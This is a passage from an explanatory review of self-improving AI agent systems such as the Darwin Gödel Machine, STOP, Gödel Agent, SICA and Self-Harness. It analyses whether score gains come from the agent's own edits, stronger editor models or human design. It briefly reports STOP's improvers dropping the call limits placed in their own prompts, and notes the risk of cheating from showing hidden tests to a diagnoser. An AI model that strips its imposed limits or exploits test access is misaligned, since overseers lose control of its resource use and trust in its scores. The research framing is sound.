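# Where a self-improving agent's gains come from: its own edits, stronger helper models, or human design

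## How an agent rewrites itself, and what its score does not show

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The model takes in text and produces text. The software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, gives the model instructions and tools such as a command line or a file editor, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the output back, and eventually stops the work. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, compares the harness to an operating system because it hides complicated machinery behind a simple interface.

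A harness consists of text and code, and language models can write both. Several research groups have therefore built systems in which a model edits a harness, a benchmark scores the edited agent, and the cycle repeats many times. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) usually do not change. Scores often rise a good deal over a run, and the builders tend to call the process self-improvement. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help.

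Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice. Instead, their system, the DGM, changes its own code and scores the new version on a benchmark. The DGM is convenient to study because they released its code and logs and described its prompts in detail.

### One round of the loop

The DGM starts from a single agent that people wrote, the seed agent, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple. It has a Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and an edit tool, which can only display or overwrite whole files. One prompt gives it the location of the code, a description of the problem and instructions for running the project's tests.

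This agent first attempts benchmark tasks. In that role it is the solver. The DGM used two benchmarks:

- SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve real issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests as the judge.
- Polyglot tests whether an agent can solve hard programming exercises in six languages.

Zhang and colleagues took their SWE-bench tasks from the Verified subset, the 500 tasks that passed a review by software engineers, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts. Polyglot has 225 exercises. Under its usual rules, described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model can see the test errors and try once more, but the DGM's solvers got only one try.

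Next, the system picks one agent as the parent and draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random. On SWE-bench, it sometimes, at random, picks one of a few goals that the designers named in advance instead; *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) gives the exact odds. For a failed task, a separate reasoning model called the diagnoser, OpenAI's o1, reads the harness code, the log of the attempt, the patch that the agent submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. Its instructions ask for one improvement to general coding ability, not a fix specific to that issue, written as a GitHub feature request.

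Zhang and colleagues showed o1 the hidden tests, which could have led to cheating. They checked the logs and edits by hand and found no solutions copied into the harness.

The parent then receives o1's feature request as a coding task, with its own source code as the repository to edit. It sees only the request, not the failed task. If all goes well, this produces a child, which is the same agent with an improvement such as a better edit tool.

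The child is tested in stages because a full benchmark is expensive. The first 10 tasks check whether it still works at all, and a child that passes gets about 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far gets another 140, for a total of 200.

The decision to keep or discard is looser than one might expect. Any child that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, the stored population of agents, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the attempts on SWE-bench cleared that bar. The score matters later, when the system chooses the next parent. An agent with score s and c working children gets the weight

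1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

and the chance of selection is proportional to it. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent at 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, roughly level with the weak one. So the search favours strong agents but keeps wandering back to neglected ones.

*Self-Harness*, a 2026 system with the same basic cycle, is stricter. According to Weng, it accepts an edit only if the score does not drop on either the tasks that prompted the edit or a second set of tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that in one run, the score of an agent using the model Qwen3.5 rose from 18.0% to 36.7% on a set of command-line tasks.

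### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each benchmark, with one new agent per round. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the seed agent to 50.0% for the best descendant. OpenHands, a hand-built open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same Claude model.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the seed agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. During the search, the DGM tested agents on only a 50-task subset, where the score rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The seed agent scored almost the same on both, so the subset was not easier for it. If the best agent again solved 38% of those 50 tasks in the full test, it solved about 29% of the other 175, which is still double the seed agent's rate. The search scores alone would overstate the gain by about half.

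The important result here is the difference between the agent's scores before and after it rewrote itself, since 50.0% is no longer impressive in itself. OpenAI put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 80.9% in February 2026. It also stopped reporting the benchmark, because many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests and every frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory.

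The edits behind that difference are mundane, at least the ones that led to the best SWE-bench agent. One let the edit tool show a range of lines. A later one replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that swaps one exact piece of text for another and returns an error if the text occurs twice. Another checked the agent's finished patch, and if the patch was empty or changed only test files, it reset the repository and made the agent try again, for up to three attempts. Late agents also produced several candidate solutions and had a model pick the best. A human engineer would find all of these changes sensible. The final agents also outperformed the seed agent with models that the run had not used, though the margins were very uneven.

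So who did this? In the DGM, several parties did:

| Role | SWE-bench run | Polyglot run |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini |
| Editor's model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Diagnoser | o1 | o1 |
| Seed agent, prompts, selection rule | the researchers | the researchers |

On Polyglot, the "self" that improves is the agent's code. It runs on o3-mini when it solves the tasks and on Claude when it rewrites itself, so the model that solves the tasks writes none of the edits. The DGM could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, which lie outside that code. It also could not change the step that writes the feature requests, a limit that *Hyperagents* (2026), which presents a successor to the DGM, aims to remove.

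### The question as a counterfactual

Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) with the University of British Columbia. Its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents the two gains as a demonstration that the DGM can find and make beneficial changes to its own code. That is a fair description of the system as a whole, but a score that rises from 20 to 50 can't show which part of the system mattered, because it measures all the parts together.

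A more precise measure of a helper's contribution is the rise in the full run minus the rise in a run without that helper, with everything else the same. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that work on self-evolving agents rarely makes this kind of comparison. Evaluations typically report one total gain for one pairing of editor and solver, and that total mixes the solver's starting ability, the quality of the edits, and the solver's ability to use them.

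The definition is simple but awkward to apply, because a run cannot happen without an editor. An experimenter has to replace the editor with something else, such as a weaker model, and the answer then depends on the replacement.

Contributions also need not add up to the total gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full run gains 30 points, a run without the diagnoser gains 12, and a run without selection gains 3. The diagnoser then accounts for 18 points and selection for 27, which sum to 45, more than the full gain of 30. Good proposals help little if nothing selects them, and selection helps little if all the proposals are bad, so the gain that needs both is counted twice.

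Zhang and colleagues estimate that one DGM run on SWE-bench costs about $22,000 and takes two weeks, and their SWE-bench result comes from a single run. They repeated the much cheaper Polyglot run three times and got steady scores, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The sources that could account for a rise like the DGM's are these:

- The agent's own edits, in the strong sense: a better harness makes a better editor, which writes better edits, and the gains compound. Zhang and colleagues credit this for part of the rise, because a control run in which the seed agent made all the edits ended lower.
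- A stronger editor. If a capable model writes improvements for a weaker solver, the solver's score shows what the capable model knows.
- A separate diagnoser, which may do the hard part (working out what went wrong) and leave the editor with routine coding.
- Human priors, meaning whatever people put in through the seed agent, the prompts, the named goals, the allowed edits and the selection rule.
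- A changed model. If the "before" and "after" agents run on different models, some of the gain has nothing to do with the harness.
- Selection among random variants.

### A rising score from edits that do not help on average

Selection can raise the best score in the archive even when the average edit does nothing. If edits are as likely to hurt as to help, some modified agents will still be better than their parents by luck. When the system keeps building on those agents, and their children inherit most of what made them good, the best score goes up round after round.

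The DGM's edits come closer to this picture than the curve suggests. Rong He used the public logs to compare each SWE-bench child with its parent on the tasks both had attempted. In the main run, the average change was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Rong He then simulated the run with edits whose true effect averaged zero, keeping the measured spread, the share of children that worked, the noise and the DGM's rules for choosing parents. The median best score across the simulated runs was 51%, compared with 50.0% in the real run.

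This is a strong result, but the simulation took its settings from the same logs it was meant to match, so it shows that selection could be enough to explain the gains without ruling out other explanations. Edits that average zero gain can still take skill, because arbitrary changes to a program nearly always break it. An editor that produces a working agent half the time, with some real gains of about six points among the losses, already has considerable skill, and that skill produces the spread in results that selection relies on. The simulation therefore weakens the case that the editor knew which edits would help, but the models still contribute to the gains.

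*Scale and Selection* (2026) tested the effect of selection by removing it from an agent that controls a robot in simulated kitchens, keeping the same editor but accepting every revision. With batches of 100, the success rate rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round, then fell to 34% by the eighth. With batches of 5, it fell from 40% to 0%. Under a rule that accepted a revision only if it beat the current version, the training score could not fall.

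Selection is also unreliable because benchmark scores are noisy, and picking the highest of several tends to favor a lucky one. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a harness that won its round with a score of 0.316 got 0.282 when the researchers measured it again. They also began to require proof that an edit's code had run at least once during the evaluation before they judged it. Without that check, an edit that did nothing can win a round.

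Noise like this cannot explain the DGM's whole rise on SWE-bench, because the rise was 30 points and Rong He bounds the noise at about 3 points per evaluation. Such noise may well explain part of the shrinkage on Polyglot between the search subset and the full benchmark.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) raises another possible explanation for such gains, that a long search over the same tasks may find solutions to those tasks without producing a harness that is better in general. A fair comparison would give the unedited agent the same budget for extra attempts. The DGM offers some evidence of general improvement, since its Polyglot agent also did better on tasks outside the search subset. But some of its edits, including the retries and the pick-the-best step, give it more attempts per task, and Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents cost more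 to run than the seed.

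## Who proposes, who diagnoses and who solves in the main published systems

Other research groups divide the work between models differently from the DGM's builders, and many still call the result self-improvement. Defining what the "self" might include makes their systems easier to compare.

### What "self-generated" can mean

A researcher who calls an improvement self-generated might mean any of these things:

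- The editor runs on the same model as the solver.
- The editor's own prompts and code are among the things it can edit.
- No stronger model and no person gives the editor information or advice.
- Each change persists, and the changed agent makes the next change.

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. In the DGM, roughly, the agent rewrites its own code but a different model diagnoses what to fix. None of the systems below is completely free of outside help, because people write the first agent and the scoring rule, so it is more useful to ask whether a system receives outside advice after the run starts.

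Recursive improvement differs from repeated optimization because earlier edits persist and change the editor that writes later ones. If an outside model edits an agent thirty times and the best version is kept each round, the score may rise every time, but the same editor writes the first edit and the thirtieth. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent builds itself tools in the middle of a task. This is self-improvement in an obvious sense, but it is recursive only if the tools outlast the task and help with the next edit.

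Researchers define self-improvement differently. Schmidhuber sets the strictest standard in *Goedel Machines*, where the program can rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) say their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement because its language model never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent modifies its own code. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) do not call a system self-improving if one agent improves another.

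The DGM and the agent built by Robeyns and colleagues both use a helper model from another company, which their builders' definitions of self-improvement allow. A run can therefore meet its builders' definition even when an unknown share of its gain comes from the helper.

### Systems with a separate editor

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), had GPT-4 write agents that ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model chosen to save money. In each round, GPT-4 reads the archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, writes it as a single Python function, and reviews the draft twice. ADAS then runs a validation test on the new agent and adds it to the archive. If an agent crashes, GPT-4 can try up to five times to repair it. For earlier agents, GPT-4 sees the scores but not the logs of what went wrong.

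The gains were large on some benchmarks. On MGSM, a set of multilingual maths problems, the best agent scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best of seven hand-designed agents on the same model. But this was the thirty-round case described above, in which GPT-4 could learn from the archive but nothing it wrote changed the procedure it worked under. Hu and colleagues list an editor that improves itself as future work.

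*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate editor and gives it much more to read. The editor is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It can open a directory with the code, scores and full logs of every harness tried so far, and in one run it read a median of 82 files per round. It diagnoses failures itself and then writes new harnesses. The solvers are OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models for text classification and maths, and Claude Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6 for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

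Claude Code edits the harness, and when Opus 4.6 is the solver, the editor and the solver share a model. The agent still isn't improving itself, because Claude Code's own harness never changes. Claude Code on Opus 4.6 solves 58.0% of the TerminalBench-2 tasks, and the harness that came out of the search solves 76.4%. Most of that difference comes from human design, because the search started from two hand-built harnesses, and the better one, Terminus-KIRA, already scored 74.7%. The search mainly added a snapshot of the environment (files, installed languages, package managers), which the harness collects before the first call to the model. Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, which they defend as standard practice for this benchmark.

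### Systems that can rewrite their own editor

STOP is the oldest of these. It starts from a short program called the improver. The improver takes some other program and a scoring function, has the model suggest several changes, and returns the version that scores best. Zelikman and colleagues then ran the improver on its own source code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here L is the language model and û is the average score an improver achieves when it works on a set of practice problems. Each improver rewrites itself to produce the next one. In the main experiment, GPT-4 both rewrote the improver and served as the model inside it that worked on the problems. There was no diagnoser. The prompt described how scoring worked but never showed the practice problems.

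An improver developed on one task, learning a pattern from noisy labels, beat the seed improver on five other tasks. The gap was largest on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle (75.1% against the seed's 21.2%), and smallest on a scheduling-like assignment problem (22.1% against 20.6%). With GPT-3.5 in every role, only 12% of runs gained at least 3%. Later versions of the improver dropped the limits on model calls when these were in its own prompt, so Zelikman and colleagues protected the limits by moving them into the scoring function.

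*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent edit itself while running. The agent reads its code from the program's memory, tests its current method on validation problems, and can replace any of its functions, including the ones that do the replacing. It starts from a plain instruction to reason step by step. Yin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for all the tests and do not specify in the main text which model wrote the edits. Under the same restrictions as ADAS, the agent reached 64.2% on MGSM.

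Without the restrictions it reached 90.6%. Across tasks, Yin and colleagues attribute the unrestricted agent's advantage mainly to calls it began making to stronger models such as GPT-4o. The agent rewrote its own code without being told to, but what it added was a better solver. It also replaced the solver in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompting, it wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle in place of the language model.

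When the agent could edit its own improvement code, 4 of 100 trials on MGSM stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had broken that code, and 14 ended below the starting score. Some human design also proved important, although Yin and colleagues had set out to remove it from the process. Removing the "think before acting" tool they had supplied lowered the MGSM score by 13.4 points, and removing their error handling lowered it by 14.8.

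Robeyns and colleagues built SICA, a self-improving coding agent, to do ordinary software work. Like the DGM, it keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always becomes the next editor. That agent reads the earlier results, chooses an improvement and codes it, so it does both the diagnosing and the editing. Agents are ranked by a formula that gives half the weight to benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and speed.

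SICA's score on 50 random SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The agent just before the peak scored 27%, and the last agent scored 51%. Robeyns and colleagues note that the starting score was probably low for the model because each attempt had a five-minute limit, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing.

Most of SICA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its human designers gave it a sub-agent for hard reasoning that runs on OpenAI's o3-mini. The coding agent's prompt recommends calling this sub-agent when the agent gets stuck. The main results include no run without the sub-agent, so its share of the 36-point gain is unknown. Its role is clearer on maths and science questions, where the main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini and SICA's edits to itself brought little improvement. The starting system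 averaged 76% across two benchmarks on which o3-mini alone scores 87% and 79%.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piekos and colleagues presented in 2025, focuses on selection, using a rule that people designed. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it scores an agent by the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score can still have good offspring. To choose a parent, it samples from a probability distribution over each agent's clade success rate and expands the agent with the highest sample. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high sample and another chance. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this clade measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but a real search has only an estimate of it.

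*Hyperagents*, the DGM's successor, puts the agent that solves tasks and the agent that edits into one program. The editing agent can rewrite all of that program, including its own procedure for deciding what to change.

The table below sets out who does what in the other systems, along with *Self-Harness*, which the rest of this section takes up.

| System | Editor's model | Diagnoser | Solver's model | Can the editor be edited? | What people fixed in advance |
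|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | GPT-4 | None | GPT-4 | Yes | Seed improver, scoring function, limits on model calls |
| ADAS | GPT-4 | None; the editor sees scores | GPT-3.5 | No | Code framework, starting agents, search procedure |
| Gödel Agent | Not specified in the main text | The editor | GPT-3.5; the unrestricted version also called GPT-4o | Yes | Goal prompt, starting method, tools, error handling |
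| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for reasoning | The editor | Same as the editor | Yes | Elaborate starting agent, benchmarks, selection formula |
| Meta-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | The editor | GPT-OSS, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Starting harnesses, instructions to the editor, tasks |
| Self-Harness | Same as the solver | No model named | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 or GLM-5 | Partly | Starting harness, list of editable parts, failure labels, acceptance rule |

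### Self-Harness, which rules out a stronger model

*Self-Harness*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues against the kind of outside editor that Meta-Harness uses. A stronger model may be expensive, it may misjudge how a different model fails, and the strongest models have no stronger model to edit their harness. So in *Self-Harness* a single model with fixed weights both solves the tasks and edits the harness, in a three-stage loop.

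The first, weakness mining, groups the agent's failures by pattern. The agent attempts a set of "held-in" tasks, and each failed attempt gets three labels: what the benchmark's checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Failures with identical labels go into one group. Failures with the same symptom can need different repairs. For instance, two attempts may both run out of time, one because the agent kept exploring and the other because it kept repeating a broken command. Larger and more fixable groups go to the top of the list.

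In the next stage, harness proposal, the same model acts as the editor while running under the current harness. It receives the patterns, a record of behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier edits, but not the raw logs. It then writes several different edits, each of which must target one failure mechanism and change as little as possible.

In the last stage, proposal validation, each candidate harness attempts the held-in tasks and a second set of "held-out" tasks, whose logs the editor never sees. A candidate is accepted only if it passes more tasks in at least one set and no fewer in the other.

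If several edits pass, the system merges them, and the merged harness is the starting point for the next round.

The experiments used 64 of the 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks, excluding those that needed unreliable web resources or images. On the held-out tasks, the pass rate of MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, that of Qwen3.5 from 23.8% to 38.1%, and that of GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. On the held-in tasks, their pass rates rose by 7.0, 20.9 and 9.3 percentage points, respectively.

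The edits fit the models' different weaknesses. MiniMax's harness now has an instruction to create the required output file early. Qwen's harness checks for missing software before starting, and GLM's keeps settings from one shell command to the next. In one task, Qwen wrote the program it needed, failed repeatedly to edit it, deleted it and stopped. Under the new harness, a tool error triggers a reminder about the missing file, and in a later attempt Qwen wrote the program again and passed.

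The editor never sees the "held-out" tasks, but the acceptance rule uses their scores in every round, so an edit that gets lucky on them is more likely to survive. A stricter test would use tasks that neither the editor nor the selection step has touched. The set is also small. The published percentages match 21 tasks with two attempts each, which would mean GLM went from 18 to 24 passes out of 42. If the attempts were independent, that gain would be only a little more than one standard error. Across all three models, passes rose from 45 to 66 out of 126, which luck alone would rarely produce, so some of the gain is very likely real. Its exact size is much less certain. For example, MiniMax improved three times as much on the tasks the editor could not see as on the ones it could, which is a little suspicious.

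Gains on two other benchmarks varied widely, with scores that combine the held-in and held-out tasks. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, MiniMax went from 46.0% to 52.5%, Qwen from 19.5% to 41.5%, and GLM from 52.0% to 55.5%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as a payment service, GLM went from 44.4% to 85.0% after edits instructing it to read every page of results before acting and to distinguish requests for action from requests for information. Part of that gain probably comes from learning what the grader expects, because GLM had previously been giving written answers to tasks that called for none.

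*Self-Harness* meets the four conditions better than most of its predecessors. The same model edits the harness and solves the tasks, no stronger model writes the edits, and each accepted edit changes the harness under which the model writes later ones. It is unclear whether working under the changed harness improves those later edits. An instruction to produce output files early, for example, may not make the model better at editing a harness, and the main experiments compare only the first harness with the final one.

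*Self-Harness* is also unclear about who diagnoses failures. According to its introduction, the agent groups them, but in the detailed description "the evaluation system" reads the logs and assigns the labels. Deciding which habit caused a failure takes judgment, and the paper names no model for this step. If something other than the agent's own model assigns the labels, a good part of the reasoning happens outside the agent.

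People also chose the tasks, the three-part labels, the instruction to keep edits small and varied, and the acceptance rule. The starting harness is deliberately bare, with a three-sentence prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. But the file that the editor may change already has named parts for sub-agents, skills and memory, and separate instructions for starting a task, carrying it out, verifying the result and recovering from errors. Several accepted edits extend sentences that people had already put there. The file also contains a runtime policy, switched off at the start, with an empty field for the maximum number of tool messages. One of MiniMax's accepted edits switched the policy on and filled in the number.

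## What a stronger editor adds

*Self-Harness* uses no stronger model in its improvement loop. Many other systems have a stronger model edit the solver's prompts and tools, so the solver's gains may simply come from the editor's skill, written into those prompts and tools.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, report a result that looks like this. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite harnesses for small, cheap models on seven routine business tasks. In one task, the agent checks departments' equipment requests against their budgets. Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, scored 75.0% under a generic harness and 98.3% under the harness Gemini wrote for it. Gemini itself scored 97.3% under the generic harness. The new harness gave Gemma a fixed step-by-step plan, hid the tools it did not need, and blocked it from sending the same message twice.

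Gemini may have supplied knowledge of its own, or the plan may have been in the logs and Gemma could have written it down just as well. Because Gemini wrote all the edits, the scores fit both explanations.

An experimenter can separate them by keeping the solver fixed and changing the editor. If the gain comes from skill passed down from the editor, it should shrink as the editor gets weaker and mostly disappear once the editor is no better than the solver.

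STOP's poor results with GPT-3.5 seem to fit this prediction. But those runs used GPT-3.5 in every role, so a weaker model was working on the practice problems as well as writing the edits, and the results provide little evidence about the editor's effect alone.

### Seven editors, the same solvers

Lin and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment. They tested seven models as editors, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. All but Qwen3.5-9B also served as solvers. To compare the editors, the researchers paired each one with the same three solvers: Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

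The experiments used all of SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each need three to six calls to real online tools. SkillsBench has 86 tasks in fields as different as data analysis and audio. On each benchmark, all the pairings had the same starting harness, tasks, prompts and editing budget.

The editors could write "skills", which are files of instructions that the solver can load when a task needs them. On MCP-Atlas they could also edit the system prompt and add to a memory file. They could not change the tools.

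For a solver f and an editor e, Lin and colleagues define the gain as

Δ(f, e) = J(f, H_T) − J(f, H_0)

where J is the pass rate, H_0 is the starting harness and H_T is the harness after the editor's last update. An editor's own score is the average of this gain over the three solvers. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Editor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
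| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Best minus worst | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

No editor was best everywhere, and the gap between the best and worst never exceeded 3.1 points. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-32B's edits helped about as much as Opus's, even though Qwen3-32B solves only 3.6% of the tasks itself and Opus solves 74.2%.

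The SWE-bench results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger editor passes its skill on to the agent. Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and reached 38.0% with Opus editing its harness, 38.8% with the 9B model editing it, and 40.0% when it edited the harness itself. Opus gained as much from the 9B model's edits as from its own, 2.2 points in each case.

Lin and colleagues examined one SkillsBench task, flink-query, in which the agent writes a program to count job submissions in a stream of data. Without a skill, Opus did not filter for the events that mark a finished job, and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Opus or the 9B model, it scored 1.0. The two skills contain the same five steps: filter the submission events, filter the finish events, count each submission separately, output the job's identifier with its count, and group events into sessions with a ten-minute window.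 They differ only in the suggested way to code the sessions.

So a small model can write the same recipe as a large one. The recipe is oddly specific, though. Lin and colleagues score each task before its own log can influence the harness, and it is hard to see how lessons from other tasks would include a ten-minute window. The example is stronger evidence that the two editors extract the same things from what they read than that either writes generally useful advice.

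Most of the average gain on SWE-bench comes from one solver, Qwen3-235B, which improved by 14 to 19 points while Opus and Sonnet improved by 0 to 4. On the other two benchmarks, the average gain is about 2 points, which is smaller than the gap between the best and worst editors. "Flat" fairly describes the SWE-bench column but fits MCP-Atlas less well, because the best editor's gain there is six times the worst's. Opus and Sonnet rank first and second as editors on MCP-Atlas. Qwen3-235B ended slightly below its starting score on that benchmark when it edited for itself (24.3% against 25.0%) but reached 29.3% with Opus as editor.

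Much of the difference between editors could be luck. On SkillsBench, the 9B model's lead over Opus is four extra passes out of 258. If each attempt passed at random at the observed rate, seven equally good editors would typically differ by about 3 points from best to worst on the two large benchmarks and by about 6 on SkillsBench. Real noise is smaller, since some tasks pass or fail nearly every time. Even so, the experiment cannot rank these editors, and it would probably miss a true difference of a point or two. It does rule out a 10-point advantage for a strong editor over a weak one, at least for this kind of editing.

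Lin and colleagues conclude that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on the solver. Opus solved 75.2% of the SWE-bench tasks with its worst editor, while Qwen3-235B solved 40.0% with its best.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) points the same way. The researchers kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver on Go programming tasks and tried three editors: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. All three wrote instructions that stopped the solver from spoiling its own tests, and GPT-OSS-20B matched Sonnet's gains. The researchers credit their procedure, which makes the editor's job easier by sorting failures before the editor sees them. They do not say that the editor's ability is irrelevant.

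### Where the choice of editor mattered

Other experiments found much larger differences between editors. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Airbnb, kept GPT-5.4-mini as the solver and tried six editors in its search method, PRISM. PRISM can edit the prompt and the "middleware", code between the solver and its tools that can correct or block a call.

One benchmark, BFCL, tests whether an agent calls software functions correctly over several steps. The other, τ²-Retail, simulates customers who want help with their orders, and a task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts. For each search, Zhao and colleagues used separate tasks to find edits, choose among them, and test the final harness once. They repeated the search with different batches of tasks.

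The table below gives the mean gain on the held-out tasks, in points, and the gain on each editor's worst batch.

| Editor | BFCL, mean | BFCL, worst batch | Retail, mean | Retail, worst batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 14.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 21.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 19.3 | 16.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.2 | −4.5 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.0 | −2.2 | 3.0 | −13.5 |
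| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.5 | −8.3 | 16.7 | 10.8 |

On BFCL, the best and worst editors differ by 15.7 points, five times the largest gap that Lin and colleagues found. The three stronger editors helped in every run, while GPT-OSS-120B helped in only one of five.

The editors ranked quite differently on Retail. GPT-OSS-120B, the worst editor on BFCL, did slightly better than Opus and cost about $3 per search, compared with $64 for Opus. With only 74 test tasks, the differences among the top five editors may be mostly noise, but Qwen3-Coder was clearly worse than most of them.

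Some of these numbers may be mislabelled. Zhao and colleagues describe the comparison as independent reruns, but its Opus figures exactly match their main results. Sonnet's Retail figures also appear, almost unchanged, in a second comparison where the editor is supposed to be Opus 4.7. So it is unclear whether Sonnet beat Opus on Retail. The BFCL result does not depend on this.

Yang and colleagues also tried a weaker editor, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each search had a fixed budget of $20 for the editor's work and all the test runs, so Flash could run more rounds, but its poorer diagnoses and edits led to worse final harnesses. They describe this as a lesson from building the system and give no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

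A third study found small differences between editors, which depended on how the researchers organised the editor's work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*, tested five editors on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.5-Plus as the solver. In their plain method, the editor reads the full history of earlier attempts and decides what to try next. Their own method, CIG, stores that history as a graph that links each observation to a hypothesis, an edit and a result, and it gives the editor several smaller jobs. Both methods tested eight candidate harnesses per search.

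The held-out scores were:

| Editor | Plain method | CIG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0% | 63.0% |

Under the plain method, the editors were within 2.4 points of each other, much as Lin and colleagues would predict. Under CIG, the gap grew to 4.6 points and the ranking changed, with Kimi K3 moving from last to second and GPT-5.5 from third to last. Switching from the plain method to CIG added between 2.4 and 8.8 points, usually more than using a better editor did.

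The reported standard deviations are at most 1.1 points, and one is zero. These are surprisingly small for five independent searches. If some of those searches were repeated tests of a single harness, the true uncertainty is larger.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared two editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Qwen3.7-Flash as the solver. They ran eight versions of their method, adding or removing parts of the graph. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead in all eight, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The advantage looks real but modest, and it did not fully carry over to the other solver, where the two editors tied under the plain method and differed by one point under CIG.

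Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang, Liu and colleagues included the solver's own model in these editor comparisons, so the comparisons don't measure how much a stronger editor adds over self-editing. In the CIG study's main experiment, however, GPT-5 mini was both solver and editor, and the held-out score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.7% to 60.0%. A large gain was possible there without a stronger editor, though a stronger one might have produced a larger gain.

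### What could reconcile the results

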